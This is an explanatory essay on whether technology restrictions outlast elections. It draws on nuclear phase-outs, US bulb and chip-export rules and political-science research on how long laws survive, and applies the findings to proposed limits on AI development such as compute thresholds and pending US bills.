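# Do technology restrictions survive elections? Nuclear phase-outs, other bans, and what they imply for limits on AI

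## What does it mean for a technology restriction to last?

A technology restriction is a rule or promise that forbids, caps, delays or sets conditions on the use or development of a technology. Governments have restricted nuclear reactors, light bulbs and exports of computer chips, and legislators now propose restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI). Many restrictions need decades to achieve their purpose, but the voters and parties that have to keep them change every few years. It is not obvious why a new government should keep enforcing an old one's ban.

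A nuclear phase-out is a restriction that shuts existing plants by set dates or as their licences expire. Germany closed its last three reactors under one in April 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since called the policy "a serious strategic mistake" (Nuclear Engineering International, *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*), but he has left it in place. In March 2026 he said that rolling it back was not possible and added, "I regret this" (DW, *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says*, 2026). Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025, but its voters rejected the phase-out on 28 November 2026 by about 62% to 38% on the preliminary count (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026), although the vote does not by itself restart any plant.

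A technology restriction is durable if, after governments change, it stays in force, officials still enforce it, and it still covers what its makers intended. A restriction can fail any one of these tests while passing the others, so checking whether the law is still on the books is not enough. Germany's nuclear phase-out has been durable so far, while Taiwan's has partly lost its durability.

### Repeal, neglect and obsolescence

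A restriction clearly ends when those with the power to repeal it do so. In June 2010, for example, Sweden's parliament voted 174 to 172 to lift the country's ban on new reactors.

Under neglect, the rule stands but nobody enforces it or pays for its enforcement. In 2007 the United States Congress set efficiency standards that ordinary incandescent bulbs could not meet. Four years later a new Congress left the standards alone and barred the Energy Department from spending money to enforce them. (The large manufacturers had already retooled, and said they would keep to the standards anyway, so neglect does not always bring the old technology back.)

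Obsolescence is harder to see, because the rule remains in place and officials enforce it, but it no longer covers what it was meant to restrict. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of AI chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast chips exchange data. Within weeks Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, was offering Chinese customers a version that exchanged data more slowly but had much the same computing power. Those sales were lawful until the government rewrote the rule a year later.

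Repeal, neglect and obsolescence take quite different amounts of political effort. Repeal requires a majority, usually assembled in public, and opponents get a chance to fight it. Neglect requires only a budget clause or an idle agency, and obsolescence requires no government decision. The distinction also affects measurement, because a researcher who counted only repeals would have recorded the bulb standards and the chip rule as having survived.

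### Who can undo which kind of rule

How hard a restriction is to cancel depends first on its legal form. The table shows the usual situation for each form, mainly using examples from the United States and Germany.

| Form | Who can undo it | What vote it takes | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company's managers or board | None outside the company | The same day |
| Executive order (US) | The sitting president | None | The same day |
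| Agency rule (US) | The agency; Congress, if the rule is recent; a court | None for the agency, which must take public comment and give reasons; majorities in both houses and the president's signature for Congress | Months to years for the agency, weeks for Congress |
| Ordinary statute | The legislature | A majority in Germany's Bundestag; in the US, both houses and the president, and in practice 60 of 100 senators | Weeks at best, often years |
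| Referendum result | The legislature in some places, only the voters in others | An ordinary majority, or a new referendum | Months to years |
| Constitutional clause | The legislature by a supermajority, sometimes with states or voters | Two-thirds of both chambers in Germany; two-thirds of both houses and 38 of 50 states in the US | Usually years |
| Treaty | Any member country, for itself | Often none beyond the government's own decision | The notice period, commonly three to twelve months |

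Company promises are at the top because no outsider has a vote on them. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations described AI companies' recent transparency commitments as "only voluntary" in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories want binding law, so they have an interest in making promises look weak. They are right that the commitments are not legally binding, though a company that breaks a public promise may still face consequences from customers, staff or regulators.

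An executive order is a president's instruction to the government's own departments, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Agency rules are harder to cancel. An American agency must normally publish its proposal to drop a rule, read the comments and explain its decision, and a court can then reject the explanation. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration had not given adequate reasons for cancelling a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts.

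Repealing a statute takes a majority, which can be hard to assemble, sometimes because of whose votes it would need. Germany's nuclear phase-out could be repealed by a simple majority in the Bundestag, the lower house. But as DW explains, Merz's conservatives could reach one only with votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany, a party he has said he will not work with. In Washington the obstacle is more often time. One commentator, in *Congress moves at tech pace*, considered seven weeks from an AI bill's discussion draft to its formal introduction in July 2026 fast for Congress on any subject, and introduction is only the first step. Supporters of new restrictions tend to complain about this slowness, but it helps protect the restrictions they pass, because a repeal has to go through all the same stages.

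Popular votes differ widely in legal force. California's legislature cannot repeal a law that voters passed by initiative unless the voters agree or the initiative itself allows it. Taiwan's referendum on ending its nuclear-free policy had to clear a quorum (a minimum turnout or number of yes votes that makes the result valid) of one-quarter of eligible voters, about 5 million, and about 7.4 million voted yes. But according to World Nuclear News, the result does not automatically repeal the statutory provisions on the phase-out objective. ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that no law banned nuclear power in Taiwan and that government policy kept it out. The two accounts are consistent if the statutes state a goal without imposing a ban. Under either account, the vote gives the government a mandate but leaves it to decide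 how to act.

A constitutional clause is the most protected form of restriction, and here too the protection comes more from the majority needed to change it than from the time the process takes. In March 2025, both of Germany's legislative chambers amended the constitution's limits on borrowing in about two weeks because two-thirds of each supported the change. Without that majority in both chambers, the same clause can remain in place for generations.

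Treaties are easier to leave than to join. The United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join one, yet in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice on his own authority that the country was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. But a treaty also involves other countries, which can retaliate or stop complying themselves, and a government thinking of leaving has to take that into account.

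Real restrictions usually combine several of these forms, and changing one of them can be enough to end the restriction. If a statute allows an agency to set limits but doesn't require it to, a later administration can leave the statute in place and not use the power. A higher level of government can also remove a lower one's rule, which lawyers call preemption. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a draft US federal law of 2026, contained a three-year preemption clause aimed at state laws that regulate the development of AI models. If Congress had passed it, a state's rule could have lapsed even with no change in that state's support for it.

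### What a restriction on AI would restrict

A nuclear phase-out has an obvious object, a few dozen large buildings that everybody can find. AI offers no such object, and lawmakers have mostly reached for a substitute, training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For the language models behind today's chatbots a rough formula gives the figure:

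training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it trains on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, which gives the six. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. On 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, that would take a little over three months.

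Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, but two models trained with equal compute can differ a great deal in capability.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply to a model or its developer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", and their developers must notify the European Commission, test the models and report serious incidents. A US export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, used 10^26 operations to identify models subject to controls, until the next administration withdrew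 the rule in 2025.

Neither threshold was a ban, and that seems to be the right way to use a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them as a first filter. Crossing one would trigger notification and closer scrutiny, such as tests of the model's capabilities, and the findings would inform any decision about safeguards. The paper also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures, since a fixed number loses its meaning as the technology changes.

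Lawmakers are trying to use these numbers to identify frontier models, meaning those among the most capable in existence at the time. US policy documents have also used the phrase "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. The term is relative, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. A law that defines its target by a fixed number therefore becomes worse at identifying frontier models over time. Referring to the frontier itself avoids this problem, but somebody has to keep deciding which models qualify.

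So far most rules for frontier models have required paperwork. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should write, publish and follow safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A pause would go much further, because it would stop the development of more capable AI systems. It is a moratorium, a halt that its makers intend to be temporary, with or without a stated end, and it could come from a law, a treaty or a company's own promise.

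No country has legislated a pause, but American bills have moved towards the tools for one. In September 2026 Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that one senator wanted a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and that another was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill. Neither had a date for a vote. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, could list three more detailed proposals, none of them law, which would restrict rather different things:

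- The MONITOR Act would restrict release. A developer would need government approval before putting out an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set up a regulator and independent evaluation, with power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would reach into development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into building a model.

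The SAFE draft comes closest to a pause, and it is also a good example of the layered rule. Congress would create the power, and the agency would decide whether and how strictly to use it. Most of the measures would begin only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

All of these can fail by neglect or obsolescence as easily as by repeal. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the central requirement of a proposed framework for assessing frontier models would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new release. A later government that disliked the requirement could choose not to hire the staff. On obsolescence, Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, says in a press release that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He has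 a reason to say so, because he favours a market of independent verifiers over detailed rules, but supporters of compute thresholds also accept that the thresholds need regular revision.

### Durability, effectiveness and merit

Whether a restriction lasts, whether it works, and whether it was a good idea are three separate questions. A restriction works if, while in force, it brings about what its makers wanted. It is a good idea if those results are worth its drawbacks. A rule that no longer covers its target has lost both durability and effectiveness, but otherwise a rule can easily last without working. For example, officials could enforce a reporting rule for thirty years, on exactly the companies it was written for, and never learn anything useful from the reports.

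Germany shows that a rule can last with little agreement on its merits. In the week that Merz expressed his regret, his own environment minister, the Social Democrat Carsten Schneider, defended the phase-out. Schneider (2026), in *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power*, said it had made Germany "a much safer place". Merz complains that the country lacks generating capacity. Schneider is judging the phase-out by safety and Merz by power supply, and the law remains in force regardless of which of them is right.

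Bad rules can last too. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead of each one, at first with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the walking requirement in 1878 but did not exempt light motor vehicles from the restrictions until 1896. Few people now think it was right to keep the restrictions for those 31 years. Anyone designing a limit on AI to be hard to undo has to allow for the chance that the limit is also a bad rule.

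## How often do laws outlast the governments that passed them?

On the American evidence, most laws outlast the government that passed them, often by decades, but a noticeable minority do not, and a law is most at risk in roughly its first ten years. This contradicts the old saying that government programmes are immortal. It also contradicts the belief that a party which wins power will quickly dismantle its rivals' laws, which *Undoing Past Policies*, by the political scientist Jordan Ragusa, describes as the conventional wisdom. Nearly all of the good data are American and mostly concern repeal, so they are much less informative about neglect and obsolescence.

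### The arithmetic of survival

A modest risk adds up if a restriction has to face it at every election. Suppose that in each four-year term there is the same chance, p, that the government reverses the restriction. The chance that it is still standing after n terms is then

(1 − p)^n

If restrictions each have a 10% chance of ending per term, about 59% (0.9^5) would still be standing after five terms, or 20 years. With a 30% chance, only 17% would be. The table extends this calculation and adds a rate of 4%.

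| Chance of reversal per term | Standing after 5 terms (20 years) | After 10 terms (40 years) | After 25 terms (100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 7% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | about 0.01% |

These rates are only illustrative, but they show why someone planning a restriction that needs 20 years to achieve its purpose should care whether the true figure is closer to 4% or 30%. That difference could easily go unnoticed over a single term.

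### Measures that barely passed and barely failed

The longest-running evidence comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who traced more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the abstract. Freitas-Groff wanted to know how much the original vote mattered, as well as how many laws survive. A popular law might be in force after 50 years only because voters would have passed it sooner or later anyway, in which case the original vote made little difference. Separating the effect of the vote from the popularity of the policy requires a comparison group of similar policies that lost.

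Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, keeping only the measures whose result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which was usually 50%. A measure that got 50.5% of the vote and one that got 49.5% probably had similar support and similar opponents, and bad weather on polling day might have been enough to swap their results, but only the first became law. The researcher estimates how the chance of a policy being in force decades later varies with its share of the vote on each side of the threshold, and looks for a jump at the threshold. Passage is the likely cause of any jump, since little else changes abruptly at that point.

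Passing a referendum made the policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. After 100 years, just under 80% of the measures that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed.

The figure of just under 80% matters most for the durability of restrictions. For that many to remain after a century, a constant risk would have to be below 1% per four-year term, far lower than any rate in the table. This comparison is rough, because a state may have repealed a policy and later restored it, and only measures from the first decades of the 1900s are old enough to count at 100 years. The other figure matters to people who lose a vote on a restriction. Many defeated measures passed within a few years or decades, and then the number levelled off.

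The gap between winning and losing measures shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. On the day after the vote it is 100 percentage points, because every winning measure is law and no losing one is. Freitas-Groff estimates that the gap halves in about 50 years. If it kept halving every 50 years, it would be 25 points after a century, but the estimate for that age is about 40.

For example, Freitas-Groff noted that in November 2023 Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier. The wider pattern was similar across policy topics and across the political spectrum. It also did not depend on how much a policy mattered, whether Freitas-Groff scored its impact on a five-point scale or used official forecasts of its cost, so the result does not seem to come from trivial laws that nobody tried to repeal. Smaller sets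 of congressional bills and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

Close votes are a special case. In a simulation of measures with more than 55% support, Freitas-Groff found that the effect of passage after 100 years was about a quarter smaller than for close votes. The effect is smaller because popular measures tend to pass eventually even if they fail the first time, so it does not mean that popular laws are more fragile.

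Freitas-Groff argues that one vote matters for so long because people stop paying attention. An issue tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to its usual level, leaving few people who will work to repeal a measure that passed or revive one that failed. Stanford IRiSS, the university's social science institute, describes this as an explanation "based on time-varying political interest". Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that policies built up their own support, which other scholars consider a major reason laws last. If fading attention is the main cause, a law's survival is weak evidence that the public still wants it. This is a problem for people living under a mistaken restriction, as British motorists did until 1896.

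Persistence was weaker for measures that had drawn a lot of news coverage before the election cycle and for those that directly affected many people. This fits the explanation, since interest in those issues should stay high. Persistence also seemed weaker where politicians could compromise, as with taxes, where a rate can go up or down by any amount. In Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form. Freitas-Groff describes the effect of attention as not hugely dramatic. Still, a prominent restriction with a number in it, such as a compute threshold, would belong with the less persistent policies, both because it attracts attention and because the number can be adjusted.

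### When Congress repeals

A referendum study can compare winners with losers, but it reveals little about the effects of a change of government. The best source on those effects is the work of Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who compiled a list of major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012. No official record of repeals exists, so they used old newspapers and reference books. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) then uses survival analysis, a method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness. The analysis calculates the share of laws still in force that Congress repealed in each period and tests which conditions raise or lower that share. Laws still in force when the data end stay in the calculation because they are known to have lasted at least that long.

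As one would expect, Congress became more likely to repeal a law as the coalition that had passed it lost seats, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart politically. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

More surprisingly, one party's control of both Congress and the presidency only weakly predicted repeal. It mattered far more whether the majority was united and whether it had just come to power after a long time in the minority. A party that has been out of power for years has a backlog of laws it wants to undo, and if it is united it can agree on which ones. Unity also had a larger effect when the majority was new to power. Ragusa and Birkhead estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in unity increased the probability of repeal by 208% for a majority like the Republicans of 1995, who took both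 chambers after decades in which they had seldom controlled either. For a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

The 208% figure is a relative increase, so a law with a 1% chance of repeal would then have about a 3% chance, and most such laws would still survive. Ragusa and Birkhead classified every bill introduced over a 60-year period and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals of existing programmes. This is partly because members can adjust a new law until enough of them support it, whereas a repeal can only restore what was in place before.

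The most cited finding concerns when repeals happen. *Congress in Reverse* (2020), as the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised it on a Niskanen Center podcast, found that a law's probability of repeal rises for about a decade after the president signs it. The probability then "drops dramatically", according to Ragusa, who co-wrote the book. Opponents may need several elections to win the power to repeal a law, which would explain the rise, and a law that survives this period has often gained defenders.

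But a law that has lasted ten years can still be repealed. Ragusa credits the Republican majorities of the 1990s with three landmark repeals: the Glass-Steagall banking law after about 66 years, the welfare programme Aid to Families with Dependent Children after about 61, and the national speed limit after about 21. Patashnik calls Glass-Steagall and the welfare programme exceptions, which is fair as a statement about averages, but they are also among the best-known repeals of the period.

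According to Patashnik, the same research also found that a bill backed by the entire majority party and no one else is more likely to be repealed than one backed by half of each party, even if both get the same number of votes. An opposition party that took no part in making a law has less reason to protect it.

Big public campaigns for repeal have a poor record. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies only three major drives against US domestic measures since 1900. The targets were the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned alcohol; a clause of the Taft–Hartley labour law that lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, which unions oppose; and the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law also called Obamacare. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded, 14 years after ratification, even though Prohibition was part of the Constitution. The Affordable Care Act survived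 more than fifty symbolic votes and then a serious attempt at repeal in 2017.

A law can survive only in part. Congress reduced the Affordable Care Act's penalty for going without insurance to zero, repealed its tax on expensive health plans, and abolished a board meant to control costs. Economists who worked on the law had considered some of these cost controls among its most important parts. Mayhew and Yan write that a congressional enactment "can be just a first draft", and on this view the years of dispute after a law passes are part of how the country decides.

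More recently, a prediction about the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy, was right about repeal but missed a good deal. After the 2024 election, Ragusa expected the Act to have a good chance of surviving the new Republican Congress. The subsidies had business support, and 18 House Republicans had signed a letter against ending the energy tax credits prematurely. Congress did not repeal the Act as a whole, but in July 2025 it ended or shortened many of those credits. Ragusa had warned that amending or defunding a law can have the same effect as repealing it, and these amendments had a fair amount of that effect.

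### Programmes, amendments and executive orders

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal programmes instead of laws, which let them count smaller changes. They followed all 2,059 programmes that the United States set up between 1971 and 2003 and recorded when each one ended or changed form. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 1% chance of ending outright and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or being altered, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

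At those rates, about 90% of programmes would still exist after ten years, but only 60% to 66% would be unaltered. The 4% row in the table above also comes from the 1% annual risk, which compounds to a little under 4% over four years. Patashnik reports that about 15% of programmes end within 20 years. A steady 1% annual risk would have ended 18%, so the lower figure is consistent with programmes becoming less likely to end as they age.

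Here too, programmes ended or changed more often after elections that switched control of Congress between parties, with bursts in the first year of the Reagan administration and after the Republican gains of the 1990s. The more the new Congress differed from the one that had created a programme, the greater the risk. Howell concluded that past decisions do not entirely bind us.

It isn't clear how well rates for programmes apply to restrictions. Most programmes need money every year, so a hostile Congress can defund one by doing nothing, whereas a prohibition stays law by default. But programmes also pay people who will lobby to keep them, while a restriction typically benefits many people slightly and puts its costs on a few companies. Patashnik regards that combination as a warning sign.

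The usual reference on amendments is a 2008 article by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who applied survival analysis to major federal laws from the second half of the twentieth century. They found that Congress was more likely to amend a law if different parties had shared power when it passed. This is compatible with the finding that party-line laws are most exposed to repeal, because a compromise between parties may leave untidy provisions that later members want to revise while giving neither party a reason to abolish the law. If so, someone who wants a restriction to stay on the books should seek votes from both parties and expect some of its terms to change.

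Freitas-Groff notes that research on executive orders has found an even lower rate of repeal than for referendum measures, although cancelling an order takes no vote. The main study, by the political scientist Sharece Thrower, examined the conditions under which later presidents revoked American orders issued from 1937 to 2013. The low average may be a poor guide to how long a controversial order will last, because many orders deal with routine administration that no successor would want to change. It also doesn't show whether the next president would have issued the same order anyway, which is the question that Freitas-Groff's comparison with failed measures was meant to answer.

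Less formal presidential choices can also last. *Persistent unilateral action* (2024) discusses the Obama Justice Department's lax stance on cannabis, which the Trump administration did not abandon. Cannabis remained illegal under federal law throughout, but the decision to leave that ban largely unenforced outlasted a change of party.

### Why one rate for every law misleads

The formula at the start of this section assumes that the risk of reversal is the same in every term. The evidence contradicts this, and the formula can be far off in later years even when it is accurate for the first 20. For example, a restriction with a 20% risk of reversal in each of its first two terms and a 3% risk in every later term has a 58% chance of surviving five terms, or 20 years. That is almost the same as for a restriction with a constant 10% risk, so a researcher who had only the 20-year figure could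 not tell the two apart. After 25 terms, however, the first restriction has a 32% chance of survival, compared with 7% for the second.

The risk also varies from one election to the next. A restriction that faced a 2% risk in four terms and a 36% risk in one would have a 59% chance of lasting all five, the same as if it had faced 10% each time. The uneven pattern is quite different for the officials who run the restriction, though, because nearly all the danger comes with one election, perhaps the one that returns a united party to power after a long absence. That election threatens many restrictions at once. If 100 restrictions each have a 59% chance of surviving, the number that survive could be far from 59, because a single change of government could end most of them.

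A falling average risk also doesn't prove that laws grow stronger with age, because the average can fall as weaker laws drop out. Suppose half of all restrictions are sturdy, with a 2% risk per term, and half are fragile, with a 30% risk. The average risk in the first term is 16%. After five terms, most of the fragile restrictions have gone, the sturdy ones make up 84% of the survivors, and the average risk has fallen to about 6%, even though no individual restriction has become safer.

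If age itself protects a law, supporters of a fragile restriction should concentrate on getting it through the first decade. But if older laws are safer only because the fragile ones have already been repealed, ten years of effort would leave the restriction as fragile as before. Ragusa and Patashnik favour the view that laws become harder to repeal as interest groups form around them. Freitas-Groff's failure to find policies creating their own support is evidence against this, at least for state referendums. Sorting alone cannot explain why Ragusa and Birkhead found that the risk of repeal rises over the first decade, since it can only lower the average risk, but it could account for part of the decline afterwards.

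### Applying the rates to technology

Few of the policies in any of these studies restrict a fast-moving technology. Freitas-Groff had too few measures of any single type to tell whether one field, such as pollution control, differs from the rest. So the figure of just under 80% after a century is a reasonable starting point for a restriction we know nothing else about, but a fairly weak guide to restrictions on AI models or computer chips.

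Among the well-known repeals, the national speed limit is one of the few that involved a restriction on the use of a technology. Congress imposed a limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel during the oil crisis, but many drivers ignored it. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways, and in 1995 it repealed the national limit. A survival analysis would record 21 years in force, which leaves out both the widespread violations and the loosening in 1987.

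Freitas-Groff tested whether the high survival rates come largely from unrepealed laws about things that no longer exist. Dropping policies that had arguably become obsolete raised the estimated effect of passage, because legislatures had often repealed such policies. This is reassuring about the referendum results, but the test covers only cases where obsolescence is easy to recognise, and it could miss a case like the 2022 chip rule. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies persist so strongly that changes in technology may do more than politics to limit how long they matter.

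## Why would a later government keep a restriction it did not choose?

Most governments keep most of the laws they inherit. Political scientists have several explanations for this, and each leads to a different prediction about which restrictions will be repealed. All of them build on the commitment problem, which arises when a promise is worth making today, but its maker or a successor will later want to break it, and other people can foresee this.

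### A promise that becomes tempting to break

The standard account comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977). One of their examples is the patent, a temporary monopoly that a government promises inventors so that they will spend money on research. The numbers below are invented.

1. A company can develop a drug for $100 million. It would earn $150 million with a patent, but only $20 million without one, because rivals would copy the drug.
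2. The government promises a patent, and the company spends the money.
3. The drug now exists whatever the government does next. If the government honours the patent, patients gain $200 million and the company earns its $150 million, a total of $350 million. If it cancels the patent, the price falls, patients gain $400 million and the company earns $20 million, a total of $420 million. Cancelling looks better by $70 million.
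4. A company that foresees the third step expects to earn $20 million on an outlay of $100 million, so it never develops the drug. The country loses the $250 million, after research costs, that a kept promise would have produced.

The problem arises because nothing makes the later policymaker consider how expectations of the later decision affected the earlier investment. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, and the government in this example has the same goals throughout. A government that wants more inventions does have its reputation to protect, which is probably one reason patents survive in practice. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments do better by following rules than by choosing the best action each time. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as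 it does so in advance.

A technology restriction can run into the same problem, and doubts about whether it will last can help to end it. Suppose a government bans a cheap fuel and wants companies to build factories for a cleaner substitute. Once the factories exist, the government could lower prices by letting some of the old fuel back in, without losing the factories. Companies that foresee this build fewer factories, so the substitute stays expensive and the pressure to lift the ban grows. Owners of the old equipment may also maintain it if they expect the ban to end, which makes lifting the ban cheaper.

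Elections make it harder for a restriction to last. Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that officials may change their minds about a policy, and even if they don't, people with different preferences will eventually replace them. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration alters expectations immediately. Investors can start to doubt that a restriction will last before the new government has done anything to change it.

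### When does repeal pay?

A simple condition helps in comparing the explanations. A government will want to repeal a restriction when

G > F + R

where G is the gain it expects from lifting the restriction, F is the political cost of the fight, and R is the cost of restarting the technology. All three have to be in the same units, say how much each matters to the government. The table applies the condition to an imaginary phase-out of power plants, again with invented numbers.

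| | Year 2 | Year 15 | Year 15, in an energy crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from lifting it (G) | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Cost of the fight (F) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of restarting (R) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Total cost (F + R) | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Result | Repeal | Keep | Repeal |

Two years into a nuclear phase-out, the plants are intact and their staff still live nearby, so the gain from repeal exceeds the cost. By year 15 the owners have demolished most of the plants, and the same gain no longer justifies the higher cost. The later government may keep the phase-out despite disliking it as much as the earlier government did. A crisis can still lead to repeal by raising the gain above the higher cost.

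Private companies would often pay for the restart. The government would then not have to pay R, but G would be less certain, because companies will not rebuild if they expect the next government to bring the ban back. In that case the commitment problem protects the restriction, because the government cannot credibly promise that repeal will last.

### Veto players

The most direct explanation is that the new government wants repeal but cannot get everyone it needs to agree. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) uses the term "veto player" for any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Some, like the US president, House and Senate, get their veto from the constitution. Others are parties in a coalition government. Large changes become harder as there are more veto players, as their views move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

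For example, suppose strictness runs from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a total ban), and the present law is at 6. Each party will accept any change that brings the law closer to the point it prefers. A party that prefers 3 will accept anything between 0 and 6, and a party that prefers 5 will accept anything between 4 and 6. If those two govern together, they can loosen the law to 4 but no further. If the second party instead prefers 9, it will accept only a stricter law, so the coalition cannot change the law at all, even though the first party still prefers 3.

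This theory predicts that a restriction will survive a hostile leader as long as one of its supporters holds a veto. It is less informative about countries with a single veto player, such as Britain in Tsebelis's classification, because one party can change the law there but may not want to.

Tsebelis does not treat stability as good or bad in itself. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, the predominant view is that countries with more veto players are better at committing to a policy and worse at adapting it. A party that can block the repeal of a technology restriction can often block updates to it too, so the restriction may become obsolete.

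Veto players also give little protection against neglect, because an agency's budget needs new agreement every year, which the restriction's opponents can veto. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how Republicans in Congress refused to give regulators much more money to enforce the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crash. The industry also lobbied heavily. By September 2013, 280 of the Act's deadlines for new rules had passed, and regulators had missed 61% of them.

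### Policy feedback

Veto-player theory starts from what each party wants, but a policy can change what people want once it is in force. This process, called policy feedback, creates supporters, opponents and investments that affect whether the policy survives. Patashnik and Zelizer credit an influential 1993 essay by the political scientist Paul Pierson with setting out the main ways this happens. Policies give people resources and shape how they see their own interests. Social Security, the US public pension, did both, and older people became the country's most politically active age group.

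Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows American reforms in six fields after they became law. The reforms that lasted broke up the old alliance of interests around a policy and got people to invest in the new arrangement. Airline deregulation is the clearest case. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines from competition. Congress then deregulated the industry and used a sunset clause to abolish the board. Kelman (2008) reports in *How to sustain reforms* that the carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, new airlines appeared, and companies invested in new route systems. Bringing back the old system would have meant recreating an agency and damaging businesses that had grown up without it.

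By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 eroded. It removed dozens of tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, with support from both parties, but it left the procedures for writing tax law unchanged, and the lobbyists came back. *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of Patashnik's book, cites a presidential panel's finding that Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005. Congress also reformed farm subsidies in 1996, but after crop prices fell, large subsidies were back by 2002.

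Airline deregulation removed a restriction, so it is an imperfect guide to how one survives. A closer match among Patashnik's cases is the US programme against acid rain, which capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let their owners trade permits to emit it. Kamarck reports that this bargain outlasted the coalition that made it. The permits probably helped, since they were an asset that had value only while the cap existed. (Later federal rules and court decisions made the permits almost worthless, but the cap remained law.)

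Six cases can't show how often feedback works, and researchers have tended to study policies where it did. Patashnik and Zelizer tried to correct this by asking why it so often fails. Their reasons include:

- **Too little for anyone to defend.** The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate aid on about a dozen distressed cities. By the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same money, and no group cared enough to save it.
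- **Benefits that come late.** Workers began paying the Social Security tax in 1937 but were not due to receive pensions until 1942. Congress later brought the date forward to 1940 and made the pensions more generous.
- **Opponents who keep their base.** Dodd-Frank left much of the detail to regulators, which gave banks years in which to lobby over each rule.
- **A narrow or one-party vote.** It suggests that the policy may not last, and so discourages people from adapting to it.
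- **False beliefs about the policy.** In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. Opponents said that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

Patashnik and Zelizer treat these weaknesses as making a policy less likely to survive. Social Security had several of them but survived because a friendly Congress fixed it in time.

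### Do bans have natural defenders?

Nearly all the classic examples of policy feedback are benefit programmes. People who receive a pension notice if a government tries to take it away, whereas a ban mostly creates losers who want it lifted. The people a ban protects may never know they benefited, because nobody can identify the accident that closing a plant prevented.

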